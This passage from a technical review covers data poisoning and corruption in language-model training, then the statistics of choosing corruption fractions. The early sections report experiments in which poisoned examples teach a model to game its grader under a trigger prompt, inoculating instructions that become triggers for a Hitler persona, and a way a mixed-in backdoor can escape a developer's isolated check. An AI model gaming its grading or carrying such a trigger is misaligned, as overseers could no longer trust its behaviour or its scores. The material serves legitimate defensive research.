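They found the same thing with misalignment. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work, under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) stating that only the grade mattered. Every training set had 970 examples. With that prompt in place, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on poisoned examples alone, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 of the examples (20%) were poisoned, the rate was higher, at 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

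When every training example is poisoned, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model could associate the unwanted trait with either. It tends to associate the trait with the task, which is more prominent, and the trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so only the trigger predicts the trait.

Clarke and colleagues put this into a regression model. The share of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger is

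L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, and a is much the smaller. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 3% with no clean data, 37% with 1,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

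If the total is fixed and a is small enough to ignore, L is highest when the poisoned fraction is

√q / (1 + √q)

The model predicts a peak at 50% when the clean examples match the poisoned ones perfectly, well above the 30% in the German experiment. The measured peak also shifted when Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment, so the model explains the shape of the curve better than the location of its peak.

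The formula does correctly predict that unrelated clean data increases the poison's effect less than matching clean data does. In the misalignment experiment, the rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matching clean examples, and to 6.0% when school maths problems replaced them. Removing the trigger from the German data eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

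Most of these experiments fine-tuned small language models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on data made for the experiments, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining. The misalignment rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the worst point in each run. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then mix it with good data and end up with a backdoor in the model.

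### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes want to keep training examples that show bad behaviour, perhaps because the examples also teach a useful skill. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour to those examples, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues showed how this works with harmless data. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

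They think this happens because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training does little to change the model's general habits. Similarly, telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it didn't help.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how far the protection extends. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 of 3,090 examples, or 2.9%, gave the assistant the persona of Adolf Hitler. When a prompt used the same answer format as those examples, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with an inoculating instruction about playing an unexpected character. When tested without the instruction, four of the ten models never gave that name, three gave it in at most 1% of answers,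 and inoculation failed in one.

When the instruction was present, the persona appeared close to 100% of the time, far more often than without inoculation. Other instructions also triggered the persona, including one never to adopt an unexpected character. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced the persona 90% of the time in others. More general misalignment fell from 11% to 6% with inoculation, but rose to 13% when the instruction was present.

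The inoculating instruction can thus become a trigger, as the grading prompt did in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. The effect was weaker when the model trained on answers it had written itself. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar weakness in their method, which confines misbehaviour to a context marked by an invented token. Every instruction they tried that contained the token raised misalignment, and instructions that negated it often did too.

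Inoculation makes bad examples less harmful, but these experiments don't show that a model trained on inoculated bad examples behaves better than one that never saw them. If the examples teach nothing else of value, removing them is simpler and safer.

### Forecasting the damage

Removing harmful examples requires finding them, preferably before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can predict from a dataset which kinds of misbehaviour it will cause. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will clearly increase the misbehaviour, measured by 200 multiple-choice questions.

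They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the misbehaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. A more elaborate system scored 0.80 on datasets and models it had not been trained on. In it, one language model inspects the data and writes a report, another rates how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour, and a simple regression combines the ratings with two background rates.

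Much of that score reflects which kinds of misbehaviour are common, since the system scored 0.74 without reading the data. Knowing which kinds are common is little help to someone choosing between datasets, but when Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single kind of misbehaviour, reading the data raised the score from 0.70 to 0.80.

They also used the forecasts to guide a classifier that removed suspicious conversations from a sample of 1,000 from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning on the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models tested, although an unguided classifier tied for one of them. When they made 10% of the data sycophantic, the guided filter's advantage grew, while discarding half of the data at random did not help. This suggests that a filter can find harmful examples at that concentration and that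 removing them is worthwhile.

The evidence from actual conversations is weaker. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1 trained on the original UltraChat data, the score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with the guided filter and 0.13 with no filter, with overlapping error bars. Chen and colleagues also found mixed gains on the multiple-choice questions when they compared the filter with randomly deleting the same number of conversations.

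A concentration of 10% is also fairly easy to notice. The system's inspector typically samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, and a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 sycophantic ones. If only five of the 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 200 would include none of them about a third of the time. The inspector can also search for specific words, but it would need to know which words to look for, and a backdoor's trigger can be any word.

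## How to find the best fraction reliably

### False peaks

Suppose corruption has no effect, so the true dose-response curve is flat. An experimenter tests 0% and five other fractions with two seeds each, and scores vary between runs with the same standard deviation at every fraction. Each fraction then has the same chance of getting the best average score, so a non-zero fraction comes out best five times in six. Four times in six, the best-scoring fraction is also below the highest one tested and looks like an interior optimum.

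The false peak is, on average, about 0.8σ above the score at 0%. Each score is the average of two runs, so its standard deviation is σ/√2, or 0.71σ. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.16 on average, so the best of the five non-zero fractions scores about 1.16 × 0.71σ = 0.82σ above its true value. The score at 0% is correct on average, so it does not offset this error.

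If the fraction of corrupted examples has no effect, an experiment with one seed at each of seven fractions, including zero, will still find that a non-zero fraction scores best six times in seven. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ across seeds, the best of the six non-zero runs will beat the zero run by about 1.3σ on average.

| Design | Non-zero fraction wins | Average lead over zero |
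|---|---|---|
| 6 fractions, 2 seeds each | 83% | 0.82σ |
| 7 fractions, 1 seed each | 86% | 1.27σ |
| 6 fractions, 5 seeds each | 83% | 0.52σ |
| 6 fractions, 16 seeds each | 83% | 0.29σ |

The 4chan experiment used the design in the top row of the table. The experiment that trained diffusion models on mislabelled images used the design in the second row, if it ran each level only once. Running more seeds makes a false peak smaller but no less likely, so if a non-zero fraction scores best, that by itself is almost no evidence that it is better than zero.

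An ordinary significance test gives too many false positives if the experimenter applies it only to the best non-zero fraction. In the design with six fractions and two seeds, a one-sided test at the 5% level would declare that fraction better than zero about 17% of the time when the fraction has no real effect, even with σ known exactly. Dunnett's test, which compares several treatments with one control, corrects for this. With five treatments and a known σ, it requires a lead of 2.23 standard errors instead of 1.64.

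Plotting more measures makes a false peak more likely. If an experimenter plots four independent measures whose true curves are all flat, at least one measured curve will peak at a fraction above zero 99.9% of the time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two fractions with n runs of each, an experimenter looks at the difference between the averages, which has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference δ has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still:

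δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting a true difference of σ therefore takes about 16 runs of each fraction, and detecting a difference half that size takes about 63. With only two runs of each, the test would detect a difference of σ about 17% of the time. If σ must be estimated from the same runs, the test needs slightly more runs than the formula gives.

Pairing can lower these numbers, because some of the chance variation cancels in the difference when both fractions use the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models with three billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests after ordinary training with three seeds, and training first on artificial sequences raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The standard deviation of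 the gain is about 0.12, compared with about 0.36 for the difference between two unpaired runs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and pairing may help less when the fractions differ a lot, because the models then train on different text.

### How much runs vary

The number of runs needed depends on σ, which varies a lot between tests. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting parameters. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to their standard deviations, treated as exact.

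| Test | Standard deviation across seeds | Runs of each fraction to detect a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 0.21 points | 1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.45 | 3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.80 | 10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.11 | 19 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 2.15 | 73 |

COPA has only 100 questions and HumanEval 164, which helps explain why their scores are so noisy. Measures based on the probability of an answer are usually steadier than those that only count right answers. On ARC-Challenge, switching to such a measure raised the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation from 46 to 382.

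Other experiments found similar or larger variation. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations of up to two percentage points for some training sets with billion-parameter models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model. Varying only the starting parameters or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as varying both.

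Some published estimates of the variation between training runs are too low to use when comparing fractions. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the average of ten tests, but its three runs shared the first 90% of training. Results in a corruption experiment also depend on which examples are corrupted, a source of variation these studies lack, so each seed should corrupt a different set of examples.

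Fine-tuning results can be noisier than pretraining results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a 1,000-question test, for which the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Error bars that covered only the choice of questions would have made small differences look far more certain than they were.

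Averages and standard deviations can also hide failed runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Results were mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size (410 million parameters) had sudden spikes in the loss and unusual final scores. If one run in five fails like this, there is a 36% chance that at least one of two runs at a given fraction will fail. Experimenters should therefore show every run as well as the averages.

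A developer who can't train with many seeds can roughly estimate the noise from a single run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. The tests whose scores varied most between these models also varied most between the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of one run. The variation between checkpoints therefore helps with choosing a test and gives a provisional σ, but a final comparison still needs separate runs.

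Some differences are large enough to detect with a few seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on the text from each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run on the better text beat every run on the other. The gap is more than three standard deviations, whereas many reported benefits of corruption are probably closer to one.

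### Why a significant bend is not an inverted U

Researchers often test for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic curve,

y = α + βx + γx²

where x is the corruption fraction and y the score. If γ is negative and statistically significant, they conclude that the score rises and then falls. But a significant γ shows only that the curve bends. A score that falls slowly at first and then faster also gives a negative γ, although its best fraction is zero.

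Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. For an inverted U over the tested range, from x_low to x_high, it works as follows:

1. Fit the quadratic curve.
2. Calculate its slope at the low end, β + 2γx_low, and test whether it is significantly above zero with a one-sided t-test.
3. Calculate its slope at the high end, β + 2γx_high, and test whether it is significantly below zero in the same way.
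4. Conclude that there is an inverted U only if both tests succeed. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole test.

An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the peak, −β/(2γ), and check that it lies entirely inside the tested range. The interval has to allow for the uncertainty in both β and γ, which Fieller's method does exactly.

Lind and Mehlum applied the test to data on income and inequality in 29 countries. Both β and γ were significant at the 1% level, but the downward slope at the high end had a t-value of only 1.85 and a p-value of 0.033. So the evidence for an inverted U was weaker than it appeared from the usual check.

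The test still assumes that the true curve is quadratic. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) showed that this assumption can make the test fail badly. For example, the logarithm of x always rises, steeply at first and then levelling off. A quadratic that fits the steep part well has to turn down later, because it can't stay level. In some realistic simulations with no U shape, the quadratic test found one every time.

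*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives a recent example. A survey had reported, based on a significant quadratic term, that workers were most creative when they used AI moderately. But 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use and fewer than 10% were near the top, so the supposed decline in creativity at high use depended mostly on a steep rise at low use. Simonsohn's own test gave a p-value of 0.81.

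His two-lines test avoids assuming a particular curve:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the data and find its highest point away from the ends of the range.
2. Choose a breakpoint near there. Simonsohn's procedure moves the breakpoint so as to give more data to whichever side has the weaker evidence.
3. Fit one straight line to the data below the breakpoint and another to the data above it, without forcing them to meet.
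4. Conclude that there is an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are significant.

The standard errors should allow the noise to differ between parts of the range. In one example, assuming equal noise throughout led to a false-positive rate of about 20%. The true curve doesn't have to consist of straight lines, because each line estimates only the average slope on its side.

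### The two tests on one dataset

An invented dataset shows how the tests can disagree about corruption. A classifier trains twice at each of seven fractions.

| Corruption fraction | First run | Second run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| 5% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 10% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 15% | 79.8% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
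| 25% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| 30% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 75.0% |

By eye, accuracy is flat up to 15% and then falls. The best-fitting quadratic is

y = 79.69 + 0.172x − 0.0107x²

with x in percentage points. Its slope is +0.172 at 0% and −0.471 at 30%, each with a standard error of 0.041. The t-values are 4.2 and −11.5, so the dataset passes the Lind–Mehlum test with a p-value below 0.001. The estimated peak is at 8%, with a 90% confidence interval from 5.8% to 9.6%. A researcher who reported this result would seem to have located an optimum quite precisely.

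The two-lines test, by contrast, shows no significant rise. With the break between 15% and 20% corruption, the first line rises by only 0.004 points per percentage point of corruption (t = 0.2 with ordinary standard errors), and the second falls by 0.4 (t = −8.4). No other break position gives a significant rise. The data therefore support a tolerance of about 15%, but not a benefit from corruption.

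Neither test is very useful when the true peak is close to zero. If accuracy peaks at 1% noisy examples, only two tested levels, 0% and 1%, are on the rising side, and each needs many runs. Comparing the chosen fraction directly with zero is then more informative than testing the shape of the whole curve.

### Confirming the winner

The simplest protection against a false peak is to choose a fraction from one set of runs and test it on another. The experimenter picks the best non-zero fraction, writes down the measure and the number of runs, and then trains new models at that fraction and at 0%, with fresh seeds. If the true curve is flat, the average lead falls from 0.8σ in the search to zero in the new runs. Including the old runs in the final comparison would bring the bias back.

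For example, a search over six fractions with two seeds each takes 12 runs. Confirming a difference of σ takes another 32 runs, or perhaps 12 for a difference of 2σ. It therefore makes sense to use fewer runs for the search than for the confirmation, unless the search shows a very large gain. The confirmation should also use different test questions from those used to choose the fraction.

### Data-mixing laws

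It is practical to train a small classifier dozens of times, but not a large language model. Developers therefore train small proxy models on different mixtures of data and use the results to predict the best mixture for the large model. They usually mix sources such as web text, code and books, but the same methods apply to mixtures of clean and corrupted data.

In the usual procedure, as *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the developer trains proxies on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and then finds the proportions with the best predicted performance. The number of proxies needed in *Olmix* grew linearly with the number of sources, m. The default is 3(m + 1), which would be nine for two sources, clean and corrupted data.

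The formula can be simple. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, borrow one from statistical work on recipes and chemical blends. For clean data and a corruption fraction h, it is

loss = β₁(1 − h) + β₂h + β₁₂h(1 − h)

Here β₁ is the loss with only clean data, β₂ is the loss with only corrupted data, and β₁₂ is negative if the mixture's loss is lower than the weighted average of the two. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best fraction of corrupted data is above zero only if the benefit of mixing, −β₁₂, is larger than the difference in loss, β₂ − β₁.

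If β₁ = 3.0, β₂ = 5.0 and β₁₂ = −2.2, the best fraction is 4.5%, but it lowers the loss by only 0.0045, about half the standard deviation between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 50 runs at each fraction. With two sources the formula is also a quadratic, so fitting it can produce a false optimum, as it did in the classifier example.

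Mao and Du also choose which mixtures to test by minimising the average uncertainty of the predictions, whereas most studies draw mixtures at random. In simulations based on 512 real proxy runs with 17 sources, their designs ranked mixtures correctly with about 25% fewer runs. For corruption, this favours testing mostly levels near the likely peak instead of spacing them evenly up to 100%.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include the size of the model, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Their additive law is

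loss = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the proportions, and the other letters are constants fitted to the proxy runs. The proportions and the scale appear in separate terms, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In their joint law, A and B also depend on the proportions, so the best mixture can change with scale. Both laws predicted the losses of larger models well. For language models with three and seven billion parameters, the additive law had an average error of 0.31% on the C4 web text and 1.17% on computer code.

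That is accurate enough for balancing code against books but perhaps not for finding a small optimal corruption fraction. In the GPT-2 experiment with random tokens, 5% noise changed the loss by only 0.2%. Shukor and colleagues also kept every source at 10% or more of the mixture in the runs they used for fitting, so a prediction about 2% corruption would be an extrapolation.

Because of its form, the law can also predict an interior optimum that no experiment has observed. If C₂ is positive and γ₂ is between 0 and 1, the term C₂h₂^γ₂ rises infinitely steeply at h₂ = 0, so adding a tiny amount of the second source always lowers the predicted loss, even if that source is useless. The developer should therefore still train models at 0% and at the predicted best fraction.

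Fitting a mixing law can also take a lot of computation. Shukor and colleagues used about 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations just to fit their language-model law, about four times as many as it took to train the seven-billion-parameter model. They found that far fewer mixtures would have given a satisfactory estimate.

Newer laws give model size a larger role. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods in models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that mixtures from its law gave lower loss on test text than those from four earlier laws. Both papers study mixtures of ordinary sources, not deliberately corrupted data.

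### How often small runs pick the right data

Magnusson and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether small models can show which training set is better for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 training sets, in 14 sizes from four million to one billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. In about 80% of pairs of training sets, the one that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better billion-parameter model, compared with 50% expected from guessing. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes was more accurate for the same amount of computation.

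The figure would probably be lower for neighbouring corruption fractions, because datasets with 5% and 10% noise are nearly the same, while the 25 sets included some very different collections. Heineman and colleagues found that small runs predicted large ones best on tests where the spread in scores between training sets was large relative to the random variation in scores, and a narrow range of corruption fractions produces little spread. Picking the best of six fractions is also harder than choosing between two, because the best one has to beat five others.

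Proxy models can be too small to rank mixtures reliably. In *Olmix*, rankings from proxies with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation of more than 0.89 with rankings from billion-parameter models. The correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters.

The learning rate (the step size η) can also change which data looks best in a small training run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version produced the better small model. Developers usually tune the learning rate for the large model, so a comparison of small models at a single fixed rate may favour the wrong data.

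They explain this by looking at one training step. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data and H the curvature of the validation loss, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η(g_val · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

At a very small learning rate η, the first term dominates, which measures how well updates from the training data move the model towards lower validation loss. At a larger η, the curvature term can change the ranking of training sets. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training small proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. Across 23 training sets, this raised the correlation between the rankings from small models and those from tuned large models from below 0.75 to above 0.92.

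Training the proxy with a tiny learning rate may be the wrong remedy for studying the benefits of noise. Redrawn label errors push the model towards flatter solutions, but this push weakens as the learning rate falls, so the proxy could miss the effect. Wang and colleagues also used each example only once, so their results don't cover memorisation. For corruption that might act as regularisation, tuning the learning rate separately at each fraction is safer, though it takes more compute.

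### Matching repetition

Small runs can also mislead because they repeat the clean data less often. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a small high-quality dataset with a large amount of web text. If training uses T tokens, a share q of them comes from a high-quality dataset of n tokens, and each of those tokens appears

Tq/n

times. With T = 10 billion, q = 10% and n = 117 million, the model sees the high-quality text about 8.5 times. A proxy with one-sixteenth of the training tokens sees only about half of it, once. Repetition then costs the proxy nothing, so it favours far more high-quality text than the full run should use.

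Zhou and colleagues tested shares of web text in steps of five percentage points until they found one with higher loss on both sides. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and Wikipedia as the high-quality data, the best share in the small run differed from the best share in the full run by 85 percentage points. The difference was only 10 points when they also cut the high-quality dataset to one-sixteenth of its size, so that the small run repeated it as often as the full run did.

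Matching repetition didn't always help. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it raised the error from 25 to 55 points. For the largest model, extrapolating from four ordinary runs of different lengths gave an error of only 1.4 points, but those runs needed 94% as many tokens as the full run. Matching repetition is therefore most useful when the developer can train at only one short length.

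The same reasoning applies to filtering, where the best cut-off depends on how often training would otherwise repeat the best text. For poisoned data, however, shrinking everything by the same factor can be dangerous. A proxy with one-sixteenth of the data at the same corruption fraction also has one-sixteenth as many poisoned documents, which may be too few to create a backdoor. The developer needs a second proxy with as many poisoned documents as the full run.

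### Changing the mixture during training

The best corruption fraction may change during training. For example, noise might help most late in training, when the model starts to memorise. A program can monitor the model and adjust the mixture as it trains, or it can learn an adjustment rule on a small model and apply that rule to a large one. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) describes several methods for choosing fixed or changing mixtures. DoReMi uses a small model to choose a fixed mixture, while RegMix-D uses the losses of small models over time to plan a changing one.

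*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) reports how much compute one such method uses. The method trains a model on new tasks in sequence and uses a learned controller to select which old examples to repeat, so that the model forgets less. The table shows results for a model with eight billion parameters. The compute figures include training the controller and are relative to a single run with random repetition.

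| Where the controller learned | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller, random repetition | 57.6 | 20.0 | 1 |
| 160-million-parameter model | 63.8 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| 410-million-parameter model | 66.9 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.4-billion-parameter model | 67.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| The eight-billion-parameter model itself | 68.1 | 7.1 | 121 |

The 410-million-parameter model gave most of the benefit with a small fraction of the maximum compute. But the controller chose among useful old examples, and no one has shown a similar result for errors. A controller for corruption could also overfit the validation set in many more ways than a single fixed fraction could. A fair test would use fresh seeds and compare the controller with both clean data and the best fixed fraction.

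Other methods reduce the computation needed for the search. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) builds proxies by merging existing models instead of training a new one for each mixture, and checks the proxies' rankings against 96 models trained on 50 billion tokens each. But merging might miss the benefits of noise if those benefits depend on alternating clean and corrupted examples during training. When a dataset changes during development, Chen and colleagues keep the relative proportions of the unaffected sources fixed and search only over the rest. Over five rounds of changes, this preserved 95% of the gain from repeating the whole search, with 74% fewer proxy runs.

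### A procedure

The following steps suit a developer who wants to know how much corruption to leave in a dataset, or whether to add any.

1. Measure the corruption that is already there. If 8% of the supposedly clean labels are wrong, an experiment that corrupts a random 5% of examples is really comparing 8% with about 12.6%. Checking 400 random examples by hand estimates an 8% error rate to within about 2.7 percentage points. The corrupted examples need checking too, since many of the supposedly wrong answers in one mathematical dataset turned out to be right.
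2. Fix the main measure and the stage at which to take it. For a chatbot, that usually means measuring after post-training, on tasks like those of its users. Any other measures are secondary, and a peak in one of them is only a reason for another experiment.
3. Decide whether bad examples will replace clean ones or add to them. An adding design also needs a run on the original data with the same number of training steps.
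4. Include 0% and enough other levels to have clearly worse results on both sides of any peak. Levels such as 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% cover a wide range while testing small amounts closely. If the highest level wins, test higher ones.
5. Give clean training a fair chance. Tune its learning rate, weight decay, dropout and stopping point with about as many runs as the search over corruption fractions uses.
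6. Confirm the chosen fraction against 0% on fresh seeds, with enough runs to detect the smallest gain that would matter in practice.
7. Repeat the comparison at two or more scales, with repetition matched to the intended run. If the best fraction moves from 10% to 5% to 2% as the model grows, it would be a mistake to use 10% in a much larger one.
8. Report a range of near-best fractions. In the invented classifier data, that would be 0% to 15%, where every average was within 0.2 points of the best.

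Safety requires additional tests, because a model can have good average scores and still fail badly in rare cases. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p ≈ 3/n

No failures in 300 trials means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, and no failures in 3,000 means it is below about 0.1%. With a failure rate below 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To compare two fractions whose failure rates are both this low, a developer needs either many thousands of trials or prompts designed to provoke failures.

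The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. Ordinary questions may also never trigger the failure. For example, models trained on insecure code misbehaved mainly in answers formatted as code.

The bound also applies only to the model tested, and training with another seed might produce a worse model. If a small number n of models trained on the same data all turn out safe, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of such models that are unsafe is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 63% for three models and 26% for ten.

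Capability and harm need separate tests and curves because a combined score could rise when a gain in general knowledge outweighs an increase in dangerous answers. It is better to set a limit on each kind of harm before the experiment, reject every fraction whose upper confidence bound for that harm exceeds the limit, and choose the remaining fraction that produces the most capable model. The tests should also cover excessive refusals, since a model that refuses everything would pass any test for harmful answers.
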